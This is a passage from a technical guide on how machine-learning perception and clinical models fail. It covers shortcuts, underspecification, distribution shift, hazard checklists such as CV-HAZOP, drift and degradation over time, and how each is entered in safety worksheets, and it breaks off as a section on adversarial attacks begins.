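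For the pedestrian detector, the zebra crossings in the city-centre images could be such a shortcut. Suppose, using invented figures, that it finds 96 per cent of pedestrians near a crossing and 71 per cent of those elsewhere. If 90 per cent of the pedestrians in the test set are near a crossing, the overall recall is 93.5 per cent. On roads where only 30 per cent are near one, recall falls to 78.5 per cent. Comparing training and validation errors, which is how overfitting is detected, would not reveal this problem.

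Once the team knows about this shortcut, it can list the shortcut as a separate cause in the worksheet and collect more images of people away from crossings. The detector may still have other shortcuts. To find them, the team needs tests that change the surroundings but keep the pedestrians the same, and the results apply only to the changes tested.

#### Underspecification

Training usually starts from random parameter values and uses the images in a random order, so running the same program twice gives two different models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe how such models can do equally well on the ordinary test set but differ in stress tests, which use difficult or altered inputs. The table uses invented figures to show the share of pedestrians found by three detectors that differ only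 in their random starting values.

| Detector | Ordinary test | Rain at night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.1% | 81% | 74% |
| B | 95.0% | 68% | 86% |
| C | 95.2% | 77% | 65% |

A team that looked only at the ordinary test would choose C, which is the worst in low sun. The training data and procedure don't determine how the model will handle low sun, and C's weakness can't be traced to a line of code. This can happen even when the requirements are clear, so it is a different problem from an undefined term such as "pedestrian".

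Fixing the random starting values can make a result repeatable without making the model safer. Underspecification is therefore a tendency too. The team can limit it by running the stress tests on every candidate model, and again after each retraining, even if the code hasn't changed.

### Faults introduced after training

Developers often convert a finished model into another format to run it on the car's computer. If the new software resizes images slightly differently, for example, the bounding boxes may move. Compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular processor, can also introduce errors without warning, as *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) discusses. A conversion fault is a discrete cause that the team can look for by running both versions on the same images and comparing their outputs. The team can then correct the converter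 or choose another one.

Compression makes a model smaller, for example by deleting parameters that contribute little. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely. With 256 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, the rounding error is at most about 0.004 per parameter. Together, these errors might still lower the score of a barely visible pedestrian from 0.51 to 0.48, and software that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 would then discard the pedestrian's box. Some loss of precision is deliberate, so a worksheet should treat it as a tendency. The team needs to repeat its tests on the compressed model, with separate results for night images.

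Memory can also fail. A computer stores each parameter as a row of bits (zeros and ones), and radiation or a defect can flip one of them. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a parameter of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the 8-bit scheme above, one flipped bit changes a parameter by at most about 1.

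DeepMutation++ creates mutants by adding noise to a network's parameters or switching off parts of the network. The mutants look more like these hardware faults than like programming mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues compared them only with faults in training programs and data, so the mutants may be more realistic as a test of memory errors.

Unlike the other faults in a model, random memory errors occur at different times in different cars. Engineers can therefore give them a failure rate and enter them as a separate cause in the row for the memory. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits. A checksum, a number calculated from all the parameters, can show that the stored model has changed, but it cannot detect errors in the calculations that use those parameters.

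Hardware can also corrupt calculations during training, a problem that *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines for large language models. Every car would then receive the same faulty parameters. A checksum calculated after training would match them, so the team would have to find the fault by checking the training run or testing the finished model.

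## How can operating inputs differ from the training data?

A detector with none of these faults can still miss people because the images it receives on the road differ from those it learned from. This is distribution shift, which some researchers call dataset shift. Researchers usually classify it by which part of the data's statistics has changed. Engineers filling in a worksheet also need to know what changed in the world, such as the weather, the camera or the patients, and separate lists cover those changes.

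### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that input together with that label. It splits into two factors in either order:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label for a given input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input for a given label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the first form if the input determines the label. In credit card fraud, for example, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use the second form if the label determines the input, as when a disease determines a patient's symptoms. Each type of shift then depends on which factor changes between training and use:

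- *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. A car may do more of its driving at night than the recording cars did, but any given image still has the same correct label.
- *Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. A disease may be rarer in one town than in another but cause the same symptoms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this "prior probability shift".
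- *Concept shift* is a change in how inputs and labels go together, while P(x) stays the same (or P(y), if the label determines the input). The images stay the same, for example, but a new rule makes people pushing bicycles count as pedestrians. If the relation changes over time, most researchers call this concept drift.

Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this rarer than the other types and, at the time, impossible to solve.

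The paper was written because researchers were using the same names for different things. One earlier definition of covariate shift required P(y | x) to change, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning. The paper's own conclusion also mistakenly describes label shift as leaving P(y | x) unchanged. The formal definition earlier in the paper is the one to use.

The pedestrian detector doesn't fit neatly into either form. A person in the street causes the shape in the image, so the label can be seen as determining the input. More night driving then changes what pedestrians look like, P(x | y), which is a concept shift. But annotators choose the label by looking at the image, so the input can also be seen as determining the label, which makes the same change a covariate shift. "Covariate shift" is the more helpful name here because the team's old labels are still right. A worksheet should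 describe the change ("more night driving") as well as name its type.

### The same model in a town where the disease is rarer

Label shift can make a model's answers much less trustworthy without any change in the model. Suppose a medical classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the share of sick people it identifies, and a specificity of 95 per cent, the share of healthy people it clears. Two hospitals each use it on 10,000 people. (These figures are invented.)

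| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sick people with a positive result | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 450 | 495 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Share of all results that are right | 94.5% | 94.95% |

The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, falls from two in three to fewer than one in six. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so a team that monitored only accuracy would think the model had improved.

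A failure rate on the worksheet therefore needs a stated denominator. In both hospitals, 5 per cent of healthy people test positive, but the share of positive results that are false rises from 33 to 85 per cent. The second figure matters more to physicians, who may stop taking the alarms seriously. Similarly, almost nobody is on foot on a motorway, so most of the pedestrian detector's boxes there may be false even if it outputs no more false boxes per kilometre than elsewhere.

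Label shift also moves the best threshold between two classes. In one of Moreno-Torres and colleagues' examples, the classes overlap slightly and are equally common in the training data, but one makes up 80 per cent of the cases in use. With their numbers, the old threshold misclassifies about 1.7 per cent of cases and the best new one about 1.3 per cent. A team can correct the threshold without retraining the model if it knows the new proportions.

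### Recognising the type of shift

The new proportions are hard to determine because operating inputs have no labels. Tasche (2023) explains that many joint distributions can match the same unlabelled inputs perfectly. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, usually that the shift is a covariate shift or a label shift.

Suppose the first hospital notices that positive results have dropped from 1,350 in 10,000 to 585. The disease may have become ten times rarer, as in the table. Or something else, such as a new scanner, may have made the disease harder to see. In that case, if 1,000 people are still sick and the model still gives 450 false alarms, it finds only 135 of the sick and misses 865. Both cases produce the same number of positive results, so the hospital has to examine some patients by another method to find out which is true.

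A team is more likely to identify the type of shift if it knows how it selected its training data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues stress that biased selection is a cause of shift, not a type of shift. Its effect depends on whether the selection is related to the input, the label or both.

| How images drop out of the training data | Possible result |
|---|---|
| A disk failure deletes a random tenth of them. | No shift |
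| The cars record only in office hours. | Covariate shift |
| To save money, the team keeps only a quarter of the images without pedestrians. | Label shift |
| Drivers delete recordings of near misses in poor light. | Any of the three types |

For covariate shift, the team can correct its test results by weighting each image by P(x) in use divided by P(x) in the test set. In the earlier day-and-night example, where night images made up 10 per cent of the test set but 40 per cent of the driving, each night image gets a weight of 4 and each daytime image a weight of 0.67. This raises the estimated failure rate from 0.0019 to 0.0046. If the test set has no night images, the weight would require dividing by zero, so the team has to record some.

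### CV-HAZOP

A covariate shift can come from fog, a different lens or a town with unfamiliar buildings. The mathematical definitions don't distinguish between these causes, although each needs a different remedy. CV-HAZOP, the computer vision checklist mentioned earlier, is the longest list of such changes.

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues followed the path of light from its source to the finished output. They divided it into seven locations: the light source, the medium (such as air), a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words to each, giving 884 combinations. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings. Nine computer vision experts spent a year on the analysis, according to a short article by Zendel, Murschitz and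 Humenberger, and produced 947 entries.

The table shows five of the combinations, with examples added for the pedestrian detector.

| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Low sun turns part of the image white. |
| Object | Reflectance | As well as | A wet raincoat has bright glare on a dull surface. |
| Objects | Reflectance | Close | The detector puts a box around a reflection in a shop window. |
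| Objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | People stand in an evenly spaced queue, and their boxes merge. |
| Electronics | Exposure | Less | A short exposure leaves people too dark to see at dusk. |

The third and fourth examples include the detector's mistake, whereas the others describe only the image. The "hazard" column of the original list also mixes the two, containing both "overexposure of lit objects" (a condition of the image) and "mirrored scene taken for real" (an error of the program). An engineer copying entries into a worksheet has to separate image conditions from program errors.

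The checklist has grown since 2015. Zendel's later thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, puts it at more than 1,000 entries.

#### Testing the checklist

Zendel and colleagues tried the list on stereo vision, which calculates distances from the images of two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant. They then searched three widely used test datasets for an example of each relevant entry. KITTI, the driving dataset, had examples of 76, about a quarter, and the two indoor datasets had 34 and 57.

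The experts also outlined the areas where a hazard appeared, and the team ran six stereo programs on the images. In all 18 combinations of program and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was higher than the rate for whole images, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rates as whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The results for KITTI are less reliable because more than half of its pixels have no ground truth.

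This is better evidence than most catalogues have, because someone checked that the entries make a program perform worse. But none of the six programs was a learned component. The experiment also covered only hazards that experts could see in the datasets, which leaves out most of the list.

In a second study, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues rewrote the checklist for stereo vision because different analysts had read the same general entry in quite different ways. Each new entry describes precisely what an image must show to count. The team also removed irrelevant and duplicate entries, which reduced the list from about 750 general entries to 117. One of the 117 is a very dark object without texture in a well-lit scene, which describes the person in the black coat by day.

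Of the 117 entries, 48 occurred in at least one of the datasets examined and 50 in none. The missing entries included dried mud on one lens, a cloud of pollen and a cracked lens. Images with hazards were again harder than average for every program, one of which this time was a neural network trained on KITTI. Results from a single network are still weak evidence for using the list on learned components in general.

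### Corner cases in driving

Researchers on automated driving use the term *corner case* for an unusual situation that a perception system may not handle. In 2020, a group at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen sorted corner cases into five levels. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) added examples detailed enough to serve as instructions for recording such situations.

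| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Local outlier | A leaf lands on the windscreen. |
| Pixel | Global outlier | The setting sun blinds the camera. |
| Domain | Domain shift | A car from continental Europe drives in Great Britain. |
| Object | Single-point anomaly | A bear stands in a residential street. |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | A fallen tree lies across the road. |
| Scene | Collective anomaly | A demonstration fills the street. |
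| Scenario | Risky scenario | The car overtakes a cyclist. |
| Scenario | Novel scenario | The car joins a motorway, which the training data did not show. |
| Scenario | Anomalous scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer. |

The levels are ordered from easiest to hardest to detect, at least in theory, and not by severity. A blinding sun is near the easy end but can hide every pedestrian in view, while a novel scenario is near the hard end and by definition poses no extra danger.

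Breitenstein and colleagues considered only cameras. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) extends the levels to radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It also adds a "method layer" for corner cases that come from the learning method or its data rather than from the scene. Adding this layer includes causes that a list of street scenes would miss, but mixes them with triggering conditions.

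A more basic objection is that a scene can be unusual for one detector and ordinary for another. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that the levels classify a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have systems that drive by themselves only in traffic jams. They instead define a corner case as an input and label whose probability in the training data is close to zero. They call a new kind of object in an otherwise familiar image a *semantic* corner case, and an image that is unfamiliar as a whole, such as one taken in fog, a *covariate* corner case. Fog stops being a corner case once the training data includes enough foggy images.

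This definition is stricter than covariate shift. A rise in night driving from 10 to 40 per cent is a covariate shift, but it creates no corner case if the training data include enough night images. The definition also excludes some dangerous situations, such as a child running out from between parked cars when the car is going too fast to stop, if the training data cover that kind of scene well. Schmidt and colleagues accept that such cases depend on the car's behaviour and on what happened in earlier images, and they leave both factors for later work. The example-based levels therefore remain useful for analysing the whole car, while the newer definition suits the detector's own worksheet.

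### Changes in a hospital

The best-known clinical list is in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues. It groups the causes of shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. CV-HAZOP has no equivalent of the behaviour category. An example is a change in how insurers pay hospitals, which can alter what physicians record without altering anybody's health. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* lists 14 scenarios, each with a question for the hospital (such as whether new types of device are supplying data to the model), an example, ways to recognise the problem and ways to reduce its effects. These entries correspond closely to the cause, detection and risk-reduction columns of a worksheet.

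One hospital stopped using a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after the Covid-19 pandemic made it unreliable. Mayo Clinic Platform attributes the problem to a change in the patients' demographics, which would be a change in P(x). Finlayson and colleagues describe a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift. A concept shift needs a different remedy, because reweighting the old data by age or sex would not teach a model that fever had become a weaker sign of bacterial infection.

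The direction of a move between sites can also matter. Researchers quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *Responsible deployment of medical AI* found harmful shifts when they moved models from community hospitals to academic hospitals, but not the reverse. The loss of accuracy thus depends on the particular combination of training data and place of use. An engineer should not copy a percentage from a published robustness test into the occurrence column, even for the same kind of model. Testing the team's own model on its own images, as in the traffic-sign example, is better.

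For models that label every pixel, Schmidt and colleagues found no existing benchmark for recognising a shift that affects the whole image, so they made one by adding fog to Lost and Found, a collection of road-obstacle images. The new benchmark tests whether a system detects the fog, not how many obstacles it misses.

### Where a shift belongs on the worksheet

A shift from the training data can be a cause of failure, a condition outside the permitted use, or a gap in the specified operating domain. Fog could be any of these for the pedestrian detector, depending on what the car maker specified.

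| Specified operating domain | Failure mode | Cause | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes fog | No box for a pedestrian | Few foggy images in the training data | Detector |
| Excludes fog | The automatic braking function stays on in fog without a warning | The car does not recognise the fog | Whole car |
| Does not mention fog | Incomplete description of the domain | Nobody asked about weather near the coast | Development process |

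If the domain includes fog, the team has to improve the detector. But a change in proportions alone adds no new cause of missed detections. When the share of night driving increases from 10 to 40 per cent, the detector misses the same kinds of people as before, only more often, so the team should raise the occurrence rating of the existing row instead of adding a row for "covariate shift".

If the domain excludes fog, missing a pedestrian in fog does not break the detector's safety contract, because the contract's assumptions do not hold. The detector's worksheet would have no row for this failure, and a supplier could fairly say that the part had met its specification. The pedestrian is still in as much danger, so the car maker needs a row for it in the whole-car worksheet. Zendel and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2017. In a *border case*, at the edge of the specified conditions,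 a program should still give useful output. In a *negative test case*, it may fail, but only in a defined way, such as marking part of the image as invalid. They note that the same rain or snow can be either kind of case, depending on the domain.

The car needs a monitor to detect when a model is operating outside its permitted conditions. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, wrote that none of the deep networks then in use had one built in. Their test compares a model's confidence scores on a batch of recent images with its scores under normal conditions. Because the test needs a batch, it detects lasting changes, such as a week of fog, better than single anomalies, such as a person in an unusual coat.

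Sun and Lampert treat data unlike the training data as outside a model's "specifications". Safety engineers should be wary of this wording because it would count a gap in the team's data as misuse by the driver. If the car maker sells the car for use at night, night driving is within the specification, however few night images the team collected. The team should therefore write down the operating domain first, without looking at the data, and then compare the two.

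## How does a deployed model get worse over time?

Since the pedestrian detector's stored parameters do not wear out, any decline in service needs another explanation. The average error of a model f shows where to look:

average error = sum over all x and y of P(x, y) × error(f(x), y)

If f and the way the team measures errors stay the same, the average error can change only if the joint distribution P(x, y) changes. Unless retraining has replaced f, a lasting decline in performance therefore means that something outside the model has changed, such as the streets, the camera, the software that prepares the images, or the behaviour of people who act on the output.

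### Changes in the world and in the camera

Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector misses 2 per cent of people on foot and 20 per cent of people on electric scooters. If scooter riders make up 1 per cent of the people in its view, it misses 2.2 per cent of everyone. If they make up 10 per cent, it misses 3.8 per cent. The miss rate rises in every car in the town at once, although nothing in the cars has changed.

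Sensors can change too. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, and a sensor that becomes less accurate as it slowly wears. Similarly, scratches build up on the glass in front of the detector's camera, and a garage may fit a new windscreen that leaves the camera tilted by half a degree.

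Half a degree of camera tilt matters if the software calculates a pedestrian's distance from how far below the horizon their feet appear. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road and a pedestrian 40 metres away, that angle is 1.86 degrees. If the tilt reduces the measured angle to 1.36 degrees, the box in the image still fits the pedestrian, but the software calculates their distance as 55 metres, which is outside the detector's specified range of 50 metres.

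Cameras age at different speeds in different cars, so engineers can give this cause a failure rate, which they cannot do for the scooters. That rate belongs in the camera's own row of the worksheet, and the detector's row can then list the worn or tilted camera as a cause.

### Changes in upstream software

Sculley, Holt and colleagues warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that upstream software, which supplies a model's inputs, often belongs to another team that may update it at any time. Even an improvement to this software can harm the model's performance. If the camera's software has always made night images slightly too dark, the detector has learned from dark images. An update that corrects the brightness then gives the detector images unlike its training data.

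An input can also disappear. In one example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbers and gives its model both the old and new numbers to ease the changeover. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model fails on the products where it still relied on them.

They suggest keeping a frozen version of an upstream input until the team has tested the new one. However, the frozen version can go out of date, and somebody has to maintain both versions. They also recommend regularly testing the model without each input in turn and removing inputs that contribute little.

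Sculley and colleagues argued from their experience at Google, without measurements. Other researchers did take measurements, by running a commercial AI program on the Scottish breast screening service's mammograms (breast X-rays) from 2016 to 2019. With one fixed threshold, the program would have recalled 8.3 to 13.2 per cent of women for further tests each month before a software upgrade to the X-ray units, and 23.8 to 38.6 per cent each month afterwards.

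The AI program did not change. Four X-ray units received the upgrade at different times, and the recall rate jumped for each unit at its own upgrade, so a change in the women's health is unlikely to explain the jumps. The recall rate of the human readers who looked at the images first stayed in about the same range. To stabilise the program's recall rate, its supplier had to set separate thresholds for images from the old software (0.27) and the new (0.43).

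*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a related problem with Google's mammography system. The system had done well on 115,973 older mammograms, but when researchers ran it at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect patients' care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because of a distribution shift.

### Feedback from the model's own outputs

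Sculley and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feedback loop. In a *direct* loop, a model influences the choice of its own future training data. For example, if a car maker saves only the images in which the detector found a pedestrian, the people it misses never reach the annotators, and each new version learns from a collection without them. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some random selection or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence.

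In a *hidden* loop, two systems influence each other through the world. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the first can change what people click on and therefore what the second learns. The teams may not know about each other. For example, two investment companies' models can affect each other through share prices.

Feedback can also distort the labels that a team uses to check a deployed model. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes how an early-warning score can lead to earlier treatment, which changes the outcome that a later audit counts. The steps below use invented figures.

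1. A model gives 1,000 patients a 30 per cent risk of deteriorating, and without early treatment 300 of them would.
2. Staff treat all 1,000 early, and only 150 deteriorate.
3. An audit finds that the model overstated the risk by a factor of two, although its prediction was right for untreated patients.
4. The team retrains the model on these records, and it now gives similar patients a risk of 15 per cent.
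5. The alarm threshold is 20 per cent, so staff get no warning, early treatment stops, and 300 in every 1,000 deteriorate.

A frozen model would have kept giving useful warnings. The harm came from using the outcomes as ground truth without recording who had received treatment.

### Retraining that damages earlier abilities

A network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so training it further on new examples alone can overwrite what it learned from the old ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the practical risks of automatic retraining, along with training that fails to settle on a good solution and results that depend on the random starting values. These risks are one reason healthcare organisations have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

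The overall score may hide the damage. Suppose a team trains the detector further on night images, and 40 per cent of the test pedestrians appear at night. (These figures are invented.)

| Pedestrians found | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| By day | 97% | 93% |
| At night | 78% | 90% |
| All | 89.4% | 91.8% |

The new version looks better, but it misses more than twice as many people by day. The team can reduce this risk by including old images in the new training data. It should also set a minimum for each condition, so that a gain at night cannot compensate for a loss by day.

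Retraining can also disrupt the rest of the system. Sculley and colleagues point out that a threshold hand-picked for the old model may be wrong for the new one. If the new detector generally gives lower scores, the old threshold will discard boxes it should keep, even if the new model separates people from background just as well. They suggest choosing a new threshold after each update, using separate validation data.

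### Four patterns of drift and how often to check

Researchers also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. The patterns in the table come from Gama and colleagues, with examples for the pedestrian detector.

| Pattern | What happens | Example | Consequence for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new state replaces the old one at once. | A software update changes the brightness of all images. | Check after every known change as well as at fixed intervals. |
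| Incremental | The change passes through many small steps. | Scratches build up in front of the camera. | Check before the decline can use up the safety margin. |
| Gradual | Old and new alternate, and the new becomes more common. | Garages fit a new type of camera, one car at a time. | Include many cars in each check. |
| Recurring | An earlier state returns. | Snow falls every winter. | Check in every season. |

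*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes both as slow changes and illustrates both with fraudsters who adapt their methods little by little. The distinction is still useful for monitoring because the two patterns need different samples.

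The interval between checks determines how long a fault caused by a sudden change goes unnoticed. With monthly checks, a change at a random time goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average and 30 at most, plus the time it takes to label the images. Checking straight after each software update avoids most of this delay, but only if the people who release the update tell the detector's team.

If the team can estimate the speed of an incremental change, it can calculate a deadline for responding. Suppose the car's miss rate starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the highest acceptable rate is 2.6 per cent. The rate reaches that limit after six months. If labelling takes two months, the team has to collect its sample by the end of the fourth month, when the rate is only 2.4 per cent.

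Checking more often doesn't help if each sample is too small. With 1,000 pedestrians, a measured miss rate of 2 per cent is typically off by about 0.4 points by chance, which is as large as the rise the team is looking for. With 10,000, the typical error is 0.14 points. A team with a fixed labelling budget may therefore do better with a few large checks than with many small ones.

Gradual drift is also easy to miss because a small sample may not include the change. When 5 per cent of cars have the new camera, a sample of images from ten cars has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them, compared with only 5 per cent for a sample from 60 cars. The team should also report results separately for each type of camera, or the old cameras will dominate the average.

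A yearly check in July would miss a recurring change such as snow. The team should compare each winter with the previous one and keep the old winter images, even if they seem out of date by spring.

Gama and colleagues warn against mistaking a single anomaly for drift. One bad day, perhaps because of a street carnival, doesn't justify retraining. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing in which the team first measures how much results normally vary and investigates only when they fall outside that range. Real systems often show a mixture of patterns, so a team will usually need both regular checks and checks after known changes.

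### How often do models degrade?

The most prominent figure comes from Vela and colleagues, who reported degradation in 91 per cent of the cases they tested. Each case paired one of 32 datasets with one of four types of model, giving 128 combinations. The models were a penalised linear regression, a neural network, and two that combine many decision trees (a random forest and a gradient-boosting model).

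| Source of data | Datasets | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| US airports | 15 | Delays to departing flights |
| Share prices | 11 | The next day's closing price |
| Hospital outpatient facilities | 4 | Delays to examinations |
| Weather in Basel | 2 | The next day's temperature or humidity |

Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. They divided the mean squared error at the later time by the error at the time of training. They used only combinations of model and dataset that predicted well at first, and only datasets without gaps or abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted.

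Some models got worse slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed quickly. Sometimes the typical error hardly changed but the spread between good and bad results grew, so a team that monitored only the average would have missed the change. Other errors rose and fell with the seasons, even where the original data had no visible seasonal pattern. For one weather model, training on three months of data instead of a full year made these swings larger.

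The 91 per cent figure is good evidence that models can decline even when a plot of the data looks unremarkable, but much weaker evidence of how many deployed models will decline. Vela and colleagues do not specify how large an increase in error counted as degradation. Of the 32 datasets, 26 came from airports or share prices, so the 128 cases are less varied than they might appear. None of the models processed images. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly says that the figure is not an estimate of the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and that degradation is a risk rather than a certainty.

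Vela and colleagues also argue that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon, which data drift can trigger but not fully explain. Their main evidence is that two models trained on the same data can age very differently. On one dataset, the neural network broke down after a year while the linear regression remained accurate. This shows that some models are more sensitive to change than others, which is useful when choosing a model, but not that a model can decline without any change in the data. The formula for the average error rules that out. Picking random start dates spreads the changes in the data over many simulations but doesn't remove them.

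Models differ in how sensitive they are to changing data. A standard random forest cannot predict a value higher than any in its training data, so its error grows if a share price climbs steadily past its previous maximum. A linear regression may follow the trend.

### Models in hospitals

Kopanitsa followed four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time. He measured each model's AUROC and calibration slope. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are as spread out as the real ones. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme.

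| Model | AUROC before release | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before release | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A slope of 0.71 alone would mean that patients with a predicted risk of 5 per cent have a real risk of about 11 per cent, and those with a predicted risk of 80 per cent have a real risk of about 73 per cent. The overall level of risk also shifted, so the exact figures differ. In the first six months, the AUROC of models A and B fell by only 0.01 while their slopes fell by 0.13, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Model D fits this pattern less well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period.

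Missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with poor calibration than changes in patients' age or other demographics were. In models A and B, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the confirmed diagnosis for model C took two to eight weeks to arrive. Kopanitsa therefore recommends using these counts as an early warning and the outcomes as later confirmation.

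This is better evidence about deployed systems than a simulation, but it covers four anonymous models in one organisation, and the associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline. Model C's AUROC fell by only 0.02, which is within measurement uncertainty.

Other follow-ups found no decline, but neither of the two below is strong evidence that a fixed model stays accurate. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that a program for finding blood clots in the lungs had a sensitivity of 84.6 per cent in a first audit and 90.9 per cent in a second. The audits covered only 59 and 46 scans, and the program failed to process 13 and 6 of them, respectively. The sensitivities exclude those scans, so they don't count any clots the program missed by failing to process a scan.

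*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a model in Moscow whose accuracy and stability improved over repeated tests. The model's developers kept changing it in response to the results, so the improvement is evidence that testing and updating a model helps.

### Where degradation belongs on the worksheet

Catalogues list degradation as a failure mode, a cause or a missing control, and sometimes one list contains all three. Kopanitsa names three "failure modes": poor calibration, which is visible in the output; degradation associated with changes in workflow, which points to a cause; and late outcome labels, which delay detection. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* lists dataset drift and concept drift as failure modes, although its example of dataset drift, laboratory values that shift because of new instruments,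 is a cause of wrong predictions. For the pedestrian detector, treating degradation as a failure mode, a cause or a missing control supports a different action in each case.

| Catalogue entry | Column | Entry for the detector | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded function | Failure mode | The detector misses more than 2.6 per cent of pedestrians over three months. | Limit the car's speed or switch the function off. |
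| Drift | Failure cause | New camera software changes the brightness of night images. | Test the detector with each camera update before release. |
| No monitoring | Detection of failure | Nobody labels images from cars in service. | Label a sample at fixed intervals. |

The first entry needs a requirement that covers a period of time. Without one, degradation only changes the occurrence rating of the existing "no box" row, just as a larger share of night driving does. Every occurrence rating should also have a date, because a rating from the year of release may be wrong five years later.

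The cause column should name the particular change instead of "drift", because the remedy depends on the change. A tilted camera needs to be fixed at a garage, while a new kind of scooter calls for new training images. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining only after investigating the root cause. Retraining the detector on images from cars with tilted cameras might make it worse for all the other cars.

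A lack of monitoring is common in practice and affects the detection rating, as incomplete testing does. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of AI in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on user complaints or occasional audits. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019 but has only recently paid more attention to monitoring them, and that few reports of practical experience exist.

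The team can also analyse monitoring as a process, like data collection. "No sample labelled this quarter" is then a failure mode, and a cancelled contract with the annotators is a possible cause. The team can cite this analysis in the detector's worksheet to justify the detection rating.

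## Do deliberate attacks belong in the same catalogue?

A pedestrian detector can fail by accident, such as after someone tilts the camera or updates its software, or because someone deliberately attacks the model. Microsoft's 2019 list separates deliberate attacks from other failures. Whether a worksheet should do the same depends on which attacks could injure somebody and whether a team can rate them like other causes.

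### Which attacks could make the detector unsafe

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It treats generative models separately from predictive ones, such as classifiers and detectors, and sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal. An *availability* attack makes the system slow or useless, an *integrity* attack makes it give wrong outputs that suit the attacker, and a *privacy* attack reveals something about the model or its training data.

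They also classify each attack by its stage (training or use), what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model, while a "black-box" attacker may only be able to send it inputs and read the answers.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible effect on the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
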